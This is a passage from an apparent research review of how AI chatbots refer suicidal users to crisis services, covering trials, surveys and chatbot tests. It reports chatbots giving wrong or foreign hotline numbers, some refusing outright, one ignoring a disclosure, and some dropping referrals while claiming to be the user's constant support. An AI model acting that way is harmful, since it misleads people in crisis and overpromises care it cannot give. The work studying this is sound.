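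Acknowledging the user and then showing crisis resources ranked highest. It ranked above showing the same resources immediately, so people cared about the acknowledgment as well as the phone number. They disagreed about connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

To compare people at different levels of risk, the researchers calculated a score:

*preference for referral = average rank of the three conversational replies − average rank of the three referral replies*

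Because rank 1 is the best, a positive score means that someone preferred the referrals. Possible scores range from −3 to 3. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, those with such thoughts averaged 0.54, and those with two or more markers of risk averaged 0.07.

The last figure means that the people at highest risk had no overall preference, not that they rejected referrals. The average could also be near zero because some wanted a crisis line at once and others wanted to talk. Still, the people crisis messages are meant for were less keen on them than people who had not had suicidal thoughts. A company that tests its crisis banner on ordinary users will therefore probably overestimate how welcome it is to people at risk.

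Participants were giving opinions about an imaginary person, so they may have picked the reply that seemed most responsible, much as people recommend a doctor to a friend but put off seeing one themselves. This could be one reason nearly everyone approved of referrals that they may not have followed.

### Calls from search advertisements

Research on search engines provides a rare count of how many displays of a crisis line lead to a call. For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for phrases related to suicide. The first of their two studies ran for 16 days in the United States in 2019, and its advertisement led to a simple page with a link to the national crisis line.

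Google displayed the advertisement 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, so about 15% of clicks but only 0.6% of displays led to a call. Each call cost $13.57 in advertising, which is cheap for a service that may prevent a death. A low response rate can therefore still be worthwhile when a message reaches enough people.

In the second study, in Australia in March 2022, the advertisement led to a website with personal stories, calming activities and descriptions of support services. This randomized trial assigned half of the people who clicked to a general page and half to one designed for their age group. Everyone in the comparison had already seen the advertisement and clicked on it, so we can't tell from the trial whether advertising makes people seek help.

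Tailoring the page by age did not increase engagement. Among people who had searched for general troubles such as debt or loneliness, slightly more engaged with the general page (23.9%) than with the tailored pages (20.3%). The researchers found no clear difference for explicitly suicidal searches or searches for help.

Google displayed this second advertisement 120,881 times, which led to 6,227 clicks and 1,419 "engagements". An engagement could be a click on a link to call a service, a file download, or more than two minutes on the website. These figures are therefore much weaker evidence of help-seeking than the 101 calls in the first study.

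People whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts clicked less often than those who had searched for general troubles (3.5% versus 5.1%). But those who did click were more likely to engage with the website (31% versus 22%), so both groups engaged after about 1.1% of displays.

Onie and colleagues think Google's own crisis banner probably appeared for many of these searches, yet people still clicked on an advertisement below it. They suggest that the advertisement may have worked because it described the line as anonymous and open at all hours. Adding those details would be an easy improvement to a chatbot's banner, but the researchers couldn't compare the advertisement with Google's banner because they couldn't tell when the banner had appeared.

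The 0.6% is not a reliable forecast for chatbots. It is a percentage of displays rather than people, and the researchers did not know which searchers were suicidal. Some may have been students, journalists or worried parents. A chatbot can also explain the referral and answer questions about it, which a search advertisement cannot do.

### Help that leaves no trace

A low number of calls is only weak evidence that referrals fail, because companies can't see what users do outside the chat. Someone who sees a crisis line's number in March might call it in June, and a survey about one conversation wouldn't record that call either.

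*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* reports that the 988 Lifeline received 3.7 million contacts in 2022 and 6.5 million in 2024. Some of the people who made contact may have found the number through a chatbot. The crisis lines could estimate how many by asking a sample of callers, at the end of the call, where they got the number.

Both surveys could also have missed people who got good help elsewhere, because of how they found participants. Ajmani and colleagues asked for the most memorable use of a chatbot in a crisis, and someone who later had a life-changing call with a counselor might remember the call instead. Varadarajan and colleagues recruited people who had used chatbots for support in the past year, which leaves out anyone who had found better help and stopped using chatbots before then.

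Other people may get through a crisis without contacting anybody. In the larger survey, 107 participants said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was a very important goal when they used a chatbot, and 65 of them said the chatbot often or almost always helped with it. These are self-reports, but they are a good reason not to treat every case where someone didn't call as a failure.

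Surveys also miss bad outcomes, because people who died can't answer a questionnaire and people who became seriously ill are less likely to. The missing answers could make referrals look worse or better than they are.

A comparison group would solve much of this problem, but it would have to be large. If a better banner raised the share of users who call from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers have begun to test ways of getting more people to use crisis services, mostly outside chatbots.

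### Why people do not call

Both surveys asked people why they had chosen a chatbot over a person. Their answers help explain why someone might not call a crisis line, but they don't fully apply to crisis counselors, who are strangers whose job is to listen.

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%), followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Fewer people said that professional support cost too much (30.7%) or would not be available soon enough (29.2%). Ajmani and colleagues found a more even spread, with 33% afraid of being judged, 32% unable to reach a professional or peer at the time, and 26% afraid of being a burden.

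At least some of the people who worried about burdening others did have someone they trusted to talk to, since only 40.1% of the larger group said they had no one. Psychologists also consider feeling like a burden one contributor to suicidal thoughts, so the people who most need to contact someone may be the most convinced that they shouldn't.

People can call a crisis line without asking a favor of someone they love. However, 27.7% of the participants had thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help, and people who feel that way may still worry about taking a counselor's time from someone in greater danger.

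About a fifth (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, said nobody could look after him if the participant went into hospital. A banner that only repeats a phone number does not address this kind of problem.

Others worry that anyone who hears about their suicidal thoughts will call 911, and that the police will then take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website about suicide prevention, describes this worry as common. According to *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, calls to 911 in such situations do often bring the police, sometimes with arrests, injuries or shootings. 988 is a separate, confidential service, but a frightened person may not know that.

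The fear also has some basis for crisis lines themselves. In a study of 491 calls to the US national line in 2012 from people at imminent risk, about a quarter ended with counselors sending emergency services without the caller's cooperation. These were the most dangerous calls, so the rate for all callers must be much lower. A chatbot that promises total confidentiality would mislead users. It would do better to explain that most callers at imminent risk worked with the counselor on a plan to stay safe.

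Some people doubt that calling would help. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, only three of the about 25 people who had tried a crisis line would readily use one again. This suggests that some had been disappointed, though others may have had a therapist or friend they preferred. Speaking of Suicide points out that some people keep their plans secret because they don't want anyone to stop them, and no wording on a banner is likely to persuade them to call.

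Chatbots may also attract people who are less inclined to talk to others. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would turn if they had suicidal thoughts. Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends and family or professionals. This finding helps correct the picture from surveys that recruit only chatbot users.

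A person's intention to use a chatbot was unrelated to their intention to seek help from friends and family or from professionals, but it rose with their intention to use anonymous sources online. After the researchers adjusted for people's general willingness to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner. The study had a small sample and measured only what people expected to do. If the pattern holds, many users who see a crisis banner will have come to the chatbot partly for anonymity, so the banner should mention that they can usually contact a crisis line without giving their name.

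### Whether crisis lines help those who call

Referring people to a crisis service is only worthwhile if the service helps them. Most studies find that callers feel better by the end of a call, but few of those studies are strong. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018 and judged 80% of them to be at high risk of bias. About half of the 33 studies measured outcomes only during the call or at its end.

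In one of these studies, two raters listened to 100 recorded calls to an Australian line for young people. Callers' suicidal thoughts decreased and their state of mind improved during the call, although 14% were still suicidal when it ended. In another, US callers' distress fell during the call and had fallen further about two weeks later, but the researchers reached only half of the callers for the follow-up. More recently, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of easily accessible services, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls.

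People tend to call crisis lines at their worst moment, and many would have felt somewhat better an hour or two later without calling. Comparing how callers feel before and after a call therefore doesn't separate the call's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway. To do that, researchers would need a similar group who didn't call, and they can't ethically turn suicidal callers away to create one.

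A randomized trial across the US national network compared counselors who had received a particular kind of suicide intervention training with counselors who had not. Observers listened to 1,507 calls, and callers were more likely to become less suicidal during the call if the counselor had received the training (odds ratio 1.74). This is some of the best evidence that what the counselor does makes a difference, since the passage of time alone would have helped both groups equally.

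A poor call therefore helps less. Observers monitored 1,431 calls to another US network in 2003 and 2004. Counselors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half of them, and 15.6% fell below minimum standards, for reasons such as a lack of empathy or respect. Those calls are more than 20 years old, but someone who has had a call like that has a sensible reason not to try again.

Written crisis services matter especially for people who have chosen to type to a chatbot, and a button that opens a text chat may well get more use than one that starts a phone call. But we know less about how much good written services do than we do about phone services. Hoffberg and colleagues found only one study of the outcomes of crisis chats and none on text messages. Researchers who read the logs of 526 chats judged that 20% of the users seemed to feel better by the end and 33% did not.

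Many callers to crisis lines don't follow the referrals they get there either. Among 654 US callers whom counselors had referred to health care, 41.9% had followed through about two weeks later. The rate was 77% for people already in treatment and 26% for those who weren't. Similarly, being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey. It would be unfair to expect a banner to do much better than a trained counselor at getting people who aren't in treatment to seek care.

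The most hopeful recent evidence comes from a study of suicides among people aged 15 to 34 after 988 replaced the old ten-digit number in July 2022. Using US death records from 1999 to 2024, Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found 35,529 suicides in this age group by the end of 2024, 11% fewer than the 39,901 their models predicted, according to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens* (2026). AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that suicides were 18.2% below the prediction in the states where answered calls had risen most, and 10.6% below it in the states where uptake was low.

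Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers can't be certain 988 caused the whole decline. The prediction assumes that earlier trends would have continued, and suicides fell well below it even in states where calls rose only slightly, so something besides the extra calls probably explains part of the drop. The gap of nearly eight percentage points between the two groups of states is better evidence for 988, although states that answered many more calls may also have spent more on other mental health services.

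## What makes people more likely to use the help they are offered?

People who don't contact a crisis line often have a particular reason, such as fear of the police or a feeling that their problem isn't serious enough. A barrier-reduction message prompts users to give their reason and then addresses it. These messages have had mixed results in trials, and even a persuasive one is no use if the phone number that follows is for another country. Some services also have staff contact the user.

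### Asking what stands in the way

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has been thinking about dying, and it gives her the number of a crisis line. It then asks whether anything would keep her from using it and offers a few common answers to tap. She picks the one about not wanting the police to come. The chatbot replies that many people worry about this, that counselors handle most calls just by talking, and that they may send emergency services if a life is in immediate danger. It gives her the number again, with a button to text instead.

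The reply can be short because it only has to correct one belief, but it has to be accurate. Koko, an app on which people help each other through stressful situations, told users that visits from emergency services were extremely rare, happening in less than 1% of cases. That may be true of callers in general, but the rate was about a quarter among the imminent-risk callers in the 2012 study described earlier. False reassurance would matter most to people at that level of risk.

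Three randomized trials have tested this idea or a similar one. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied Koko's users (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) ran their trial on the website of the Dutch national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention (*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*). Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) tried a one-minute exercise with people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis and referred to Koko (*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*).

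| Trial | Group given something extra | Comparison group | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | 775 people saw a list of crisis services and a question about using them; reluctant users also saw answers to common worries | 805 people saw the list only | Reported trying a service | 48.9% against 39.8% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | 610 people named their reason for not calling and got a text that answered it | 612 people named their reason and got a general text | Clicked a link to the helpline | 33.1% against 35.7% |
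| Cohen and colleagues | A one-minute exercise | The 988 number | Reported using the resources offered | 78.0% against 38.6% |

Koko randomly split 39,450 new users into two groups as they signed up in August and September 2017. The trial covers the 1,580 who later wrote a post that Koko's software or moderators classified as a possible crisis. After showing the list of services, the app asked the first group how likely they were to try one. Only 21.8% said "very likely", and those users could carry on without further messages. The others saw a menu of worries. Just over half (53.1%) said they only wanted to chat, 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, and 13.7% said they had no phone.

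The app sent a follow-up question five hours later, and people typically answered it about 11 hours after seeing the list. The difference between the groups is easier to judge as the number of people who must see the message for one more of them to use a service:

*people shown the message per extra user = 1 ÷ (share using a service with the message − share without it)*

With shares of 48.9% and 39.8%, about 11 people would have to receive the message for one more person to use the help. But only 41.3% of participants replied to the follow-up. If none of the others used any help, the shares would be 20.5% and 16.1%, and the number would rise to about 23. Either figure would be good for a message that costs almost nothing to send. However, the people who didn't reply were slightly more likely to be at high risk, so the trial provides the least evidence about those who most need help.

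About 3,800 people a month take a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's website. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% of those with severe scores go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited people with severe scores who had not said they were very likely to get in touch. The tailored text gave friendly advice, one quotation from someone who had sought help, and two from counselors.

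The tailored text did not increase clicks on the helpline link, the trial's primary outcome (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). The researchers also found no clear difference for men or for people aged 40 to 70, whom the helpline particularly wants to reach. Of the 1,222 people in the trial, 36.8% closed the page before the end. The rate was slightly higher in the group that saw the tailored text (39.5% against 34.2%), perhaps because the text was longer, although chance could also explain the gap.

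The tailored text did raise people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rose from 2.41 to 2.78, while the comparison group's rose from 2.40 to 2.55. In Koko's data, such statements only partly predicted what users later reported doing. Of the users who had said they were very likely to try a service, 69.0% later reported doing so, but so did 43.3% of those who had said it was not likely.

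The trials' results may differ because their comparison groups saw different things. On Koko, only the first group had to think about whether they would use a crisis service. In the Dutch trial, everyone had to say what was stopping them, and only the answer they received differed. Asking people what is stopping them may therefore help more than the answer they get. This would fit another result from Koko, where people who opened more of the answers were no more likely to report using a service. The explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two trials also measured different things at different times.

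About a third of people in each Dutch group clicked the helpline link, well above the usual figure of under 10%, even though the trial had excluded the keenest visitors. Some of the difference may be because participants had volunteered for a study, or because the trial ended with a simple choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". A chatbot company could easily test whether a crisis referral works better when it ends with a choice like that.

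Some objections to using crisis services can't be answered with facts. When Koko's team asked users why they had avoided these services, one of the most common reasons was that they weren't in danger and could handle things themselves. The team left this reason off the menu because it couldn't know whether the person was mistaken, and a reply telling them so might feel dismissive. In the Dutch helpline's trial, the most common barrier was a similar belief, that the person's problems weren't serious enough, and the helpline did try to answer it.

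### Clicks, self-reports and real contact

None of these trials checked whether the person had contacted a crisis service. The Dutch helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could count clicks but not calls. Koko asked users whether they had tried any of the resources, and some may have said yes after only opening a web page. About four in ten of those who reported trying a resource did not say which one. Among those who did, far more named a text service than a telephone line.

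Among Koko users who had said that the software was wrong and they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had denied a real crisis. Users may also have looked at a service out of curiosity and counted that as trying it.

The 78.0% in Cohen and colleagues' trial should be read with even more care, because "resources" can mean more than crisis lines. Koko also offers its own courses, which take five to eight minutes according to *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022). A course may help someone who never contacts anyone. Cohen and colleagues also found that hopelessness fell further after the exercise than after the 988 number alone. That result comes from about 155 people, who gave their ratings ten minutes later, and the true effect could be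 close to zero. Robert Morris, a co-founder of Koko, was an author of both Koko trials.

The courses could still fill a gap left by crisis lines. Koko shows people who say they self-injure a list of crisis lines and a course on self-injury that teaches other ways of coping. Teenagers who finished the course had a stronger desire to stop hurting themselves than when they started. Dobias and colleagues had no comparison group and measured only those who finished, but the content at least suits people who self-injure without wanting to die.

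The most discouraging result comes from a study that gave people barrier-reduction messages repeatedly. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, recruited 74 US adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For two weeks, participants received six short surveys a day on their phones. When someone rated their intent to act above 1 out of 10, a tool called ResourceBot offered services to call or text, asked what might stop them from using these services and responded to the reason they gave, at most once a day.

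In a study by Coppersmith and colleagues, the tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and answered it 87% of the time. In surveys sent an hour later, none reported using a crisis service. The group was too small for this to prove that the tool never works. If 8% of such people would use a service, a group of 36 would still include none about one time in 20. An hour is also a short time to decide to call a stranger, and the study had no comparison group.

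Most participants had never called a crisis line (66%) or texted one (78%). Those who had called rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. Among people who saw ResourceBot but didn't use a service, the most common reason given was that they didn't think it would help. A message about privacy or the police doesn't address that doubt in someone who has called before and found it useless. Repetition may also have made the messages less effective, since 28 people used the tool more than once and its messages never changed. But people gave similar answers the first time they used it, so habituation can't be the whole explanation.

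The ResourceBot study also shows that people can view crisis services far more often than they contact them. Participants could open a list of crisis services in their app at any time, and they viewed a service on it 199 times. In their daily surveys over the same period, they reported only one call to a crisis line, though they may have made others, since many surveys went unanswered. A company that counted those 199 views as people getting help would have greatly overestimated how often they got it.

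Crisis services can track how many people contact them after a chatbot referral. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, describes an Irish messaging service that more young people are contacting after a chatbot referred them. The service says these young people are in greater distress and take longer to calm. So some referrals lead to contact, although the rise may only mean that more young people use chatbots. Their greater distress could mean that chatbots refer only the most serious cases, or that people spend too long with the chatbot before getting in touch.

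### Wrong numbers and late referrals

A user who is ready to call can still receive a number that doesn't work for them. Hart (2025) tested this from London for an article in The Verge, *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*. He told several chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave him correct British services at once. Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, though some also gave a few international numbers or asked where he was.

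Meta AI refused to answer, which the company blamed on a technical fault it said it had since fixed. Grok also refused but pointed him to an international suicide prevention organization. A Replika character ignored his message and chatted about its own name, then gave British numbers when he asked again. Ash, an app built for mental health support, suggested the American 988 line in its reply but showed a pop-up with correct local services. The pop-up might have kept a user from calling the wrong number, but a person in distress shouldn't have to work out which one to trust.

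Hart's test was a snapshot by one reporter. The failures are more worrying because his request was simple. He had stated the risk openly and asked for exactly the help that these companies want people to use. Claude and Meta AI also had the information they needed, since both could identify his location when he asked. A chatbot without that information can ask for the user's country before giving a number. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hart that people in acute distress may give up, or take an unhelpful answer as more proof that things are hopeless. She recommended offering a few local options that users can tap to call, text or chat.

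Timing and layout can also make help harder to use. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues sent scripted messages to seven chatbots in May 2024, including some from a fictional user who became suicidal. Only three chatbots gave a specific number to call. Claude and a Character.AI character didn't give theirs until two messages after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and the user couldn't tap either number to call it. Gemini gave links to a crisis line even before the disclosure.

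Seventeen therapists then read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They wanted direct links to crisis lines, and one said that emergency advice should come in the first sentence because a highly stressed person won't read everything. That is a particular problem for chatbots, which wrote an average of 1,415 words across the scripted conversations, compared with 393 for the therapists. Several therapists also objected to the tone. The chatbots gave firm advice about everyday problems but became vague in the crisis, when a therapist would become more direct.

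In a test of 29 chatbots described by Scienceline, six never suggested emergency care, and the researchers judged none of the 29 responses adequate. Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and found that it often referred users to a crisis line but frequently gave the wrong phone number. A language model writes phone numbers the way it writes any other text, so it can produce a plausible but wrong one. A banner that takes its numbers from a checked list avoids that risk.

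Newer models still sometimes give unsuitable referrals or none at all. In the 2026 test by Liao and colleagues, Grok 4.3 gave a simulated teenager two American crisis numbers, although the simulated users spoke in ways typical of Singapore. In another conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to a suicidal wish to escape by suggesting distractions, with no referral in that reply. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) probably covers the same research. It reports that the company Scale AI found no referral in 35% of its test conversations, and that the problem was worst in conversations with several turns. The headline is misleading because the 35% refers to conversations, not chatbots.

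A chatbot with a high referral rate may still have some of these faults. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026), for example, counts a passing mention of 988 as a referral, and records separately whether the chatbot named a specific service. It would help if companies published a stricter figure, the share of referrals that contain a working local number the user can tap.

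### When staff contact the user

Someone can call people who won't call a crisis service themselves. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested this with Sona, a chatbot for mental well-being. In July 2026 they recruited 650 US adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. A team of clinicians received an alert if someone reported in a questionnaire thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, or if a classifier found signs of risk in a conversation with the chatbot.

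Over about a month, 172 people triggered 284 alerts. Clinicians first tried to reach the person after a median of seven minutes, based on the 91 alerts with usable times. If nobody answered, they kept trying over the next three days. They reached 73 people, or 42%. Only 50 of the alerts came from conversations, so the study mainly tests follow-up to a questionnaire. A general-purpose chatbot relying only on conversations would miss people who tick a box on a form but never mention suicide in a chat.

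An earlier round in April used only phone calls and email, and staff reached 25 of 81 people (31%). The July team added text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 alerts that led to contact. Hardly anyone replied to email. The two rounds recruited different people, so texting may not explain the whole improvement, but it is inexpensive to add.

Most of the people reached were not in immediate danger. Clinicians completed 71 risk assessments with 53 people. In 30 assessments, the person reported no recent suicidal thoughts and no past attempt. In another 40, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, but no current suicidal thoughts. Clinicians found current suicidal thoughts in only one assessment. Fifteen people made a safety plan. Of the 73, 44 were already receiving mental health support, so for many of them a call to their own therapist might have been better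 than a call from a stranger.

The case of the participant with current suicidal thoughts shows that outreach can go wrong even when the alert works. After an alert at the start of the study, staff tried to reach this person by phone, email and text, without success. A month later, after a second alert, the participant answered by text and described a concrete plan, but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service to check on the participant. Police visited, and the participant denied wanting to die and did not go to a hospital. Many Koko users had said they feared this kind of visit.

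People who ignored the clinicians often kept talking to the chatbot. Of the 99 people whom staff never reached, 55 returned to Sona after the day of their first alert and had 546 more conversations. The chatbot could have used those conversations to try again, for example by asking how the person would like a clinician to get in touch. Glasner and colleagues suggest testing follow-up messages from the chatbot.

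In interviews, seven participants generally welcomed the contact but were surprised that a real person had called. Some remembered the warning that this could happen but still hadn't expected it. One suggested putting the warning on a clear page at sign-up instead of in a line in the terms of service. That would be fairer to users, but it may also make some people hide suicidal thoughts to avoid a call. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether outreach made anyone safer.

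The cost of staffing is another obstacle. If clinicians spent half an hour on each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week estimated earlier, the work would take 15,000 clinicians working 40 hours a week. Round-the-clock cover matters too. Sona's clinicians worked five days a week, but eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. A large company would probably have to reserve outreach for the most serious cases or pass users to existing crisis services.

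### Alerting a parent or chosen contact

A company can avoid most of that staffing problem by alerting someone the user already knows. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does this for adults who set it up, and parents of teenagers can receive alerts through linked accounts. A friend or parent can, for example, sit with the person overnight, which neither a chatbot nor a crisis counselor can do. They can also help someone who would never press a call button.

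The adult feature only helps people who have found it and set it up. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that both steps may be difficult for someone already in crisis. The feature also can't help the many chatbot users who have no one they trust enough to name. Companies could offer it when people open an account, while they are calm and have time to choose.

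Alerting family or friends takes away some of a user's privacy, especially when the alert is wrong. With the detector in the earlier worked example, 88 of every 100 automatic alerts would worry family or friends needlessly. Human reviewers can catch many of these errors, but then a stranger has to read a private conversation.

Parent alerts raise a harder problem because teenagers have less control over who receives them. Dobias and colleagues note that teenagers often fear a caregiver will become involved without their consent. A teenager who expects an alert may use an account that isn't linked to a parent, or stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. For some teenagers, the parent is part of the crisis, so a system that can alert only a parent is risky. Letting teenagers name another trusted adult in advance would be safer.

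Telling the user before sending an alert, as ChatGPT does with Trusted Contact, gives them a chance to speak to their contact first. A chatbot could also help the user write a short message to send to someone they choose. The message would reveal only what the user wanted to share, and a false alarm would do them very little harm. This would not help someone who refused to contact anyone, so companies would still have to decide when the danger is serious enough to act without the user's agreement.

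## What should a chatbot do when the user turns the referral down?

California's SB 243 and similar laws require companion chatbots to refer users at risk to a crisis line, but don't specify what the chatbot should do if the user refuses. Most safety tests don't cover this either, though refusals are probably common, especially among the people at greatest risk.

### Why people at higher risk may refuse more often

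Psychologists call it help negation when people with more severe symptoms are less willing to seek help. *The Perceived Stigma Reduction Expressed by Young Adults* cites an Australian online survey in which people with suicidal thoughts viewed seeking help more negatively, and had less intention of seeking it, than people without such thoughts.

Similarly, in *The impact of attitudes as a mediator*, people who were currently injuring themselves were less willing to seek help than people who had stopped. Those who had stopped had much the same attitudes as people who had never self-injured. This comparison between groups can't show whether reluctance fades once the self-injury ends or whether people who are open to help are more likely to stop.

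Some people have good reasons for refusing help, so a refusal isn't necessarily a symptom. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* suggests that people who didn't get the help they needed in the past may come to see asking as futile. Others keep quiet out of shame or fear of how people will react, according to qualitative studies reviewed in *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*.

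That review also covers ten quantitative studies of stigma and help-seeking. Six found that stigma mostly discouraged people from seeking help, but two found that it encouraged them. In one study, stigma made people more inclined to turn to professionals and less inclined to turn to friends and family. A user who refuses to tell their mother may therefore still be willing to text a stranger, which a chatbot will miss if it treats the first refusal as a refusal of all help.

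### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. They believe their study is the first to test what happens after a user refuses a referral.

Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a wish to be dead, five active thoughts of suicide, and five intent to act. The researchers used each statement ten times with each chatbot. Once the chatbot made a referral, the simulated user declined it. If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. After the tenth refusal, or as soon as a reply contained no referral, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

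The main outcome was persistence, the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. A chatbot that repeated its advice after the first and second refusals but not after the third would score 2. Even a suggestion to be near another person counted as a referral.

The chatbots behaved almost identically until the user first turned down a referral. All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly every first referral named a specific source of help, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

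The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after users refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through only 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help at the first refusal in half or more of their conversations, but 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth. In the overall comparison, the differences in persistence between companies' flagship and cheaper models could easily have been due to chance.

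The table shows six of the chatbots, from most to least persistent. Columns two to four give the share of replies after a refusal, and the last column gives the share of conversations.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
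| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

The chatbots rarely asked why the user had refused. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user. This count leaves out replies that guessed at a worry and answered it, for example by adding that a service was free and confidential. The 2.0% mostly reflects the most persistent chatbots, which contributed most of the replies because their users had to refuse so many times. But even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only 12.2% of its replies after a refusal.

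Chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the danger was greater. They kept recommending help through an average of 3.01 refusals after a wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent. The seriousness of the opening statement had a larger effect after the user changed the subject. Chatbots then recommended help again in 40.0% of conversations that began with a wish to be dead and 68.4% of those that began with intent. In almost a third of the conversations that began with intent, the chatbot discussed the new subject, medieval history, without recommending help again.

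### Why persistence is a poor score

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent in repeating its advice after a refusal, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least. But Gemini almost never asked whether the user was safe, while Claude asked in every reply after a refusal. Gemini repeated its advice up to ten times to someone who had said they wanted to talk, and hardly ever offered to keep talking. The researchers checked whether Gemini's replies were stock messages from a filter and found that no two were the same.

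The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini. Claude usually dropped the referral at once, so its 100% comes from only about 150 replies, roughly one per conversation, while Gemini's 2.0% comes from nearly 1,500. Nobody knows whether Claude would have kept asking through ten refusals.

The persistence score also doesn't show whether a chatbot has stopped recommending help for good or only paused. The script changed the subject as soon as one reply contained no referral, so a chatbot that would have discussed the user's feelings first and returned to the crisis line later got the same score as one that had given up on the referral. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both among the five least persistent chatbots, but after the change of subject, Claude recommended help again in 76.0% of conversations and DeepSeek in 1.3%.

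Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions persisted less in all five pairs they compared, but the changes were very uneven and don't clearly show a general decline in safety. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. In the Gemini Flash line it fell from 9.94 to 9.33, partly because of blank replies. Both Claude lines had started near zero, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more likely than Claude Opus 5 to return to the referral after the subject changed (76.0% against 58.7%). The clearest decline was in OpenAI's Luna models, where the newer version returned to the referral less often (54.7% against 89.3%) and asked about safety less often after the subject changed.

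More worryingly, the chatbots that gave up on referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation between the chatbots' rankings for persistence and for this behavior was −0.80, where −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers for two countries. After the user declined, it wrote "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about safety in that reply but made no referral.

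Such a reply may comfort someone who expects to be abandoned. It also promises more than a chatbot can deliver, because the chatbot can't check on anyone who closes the app.

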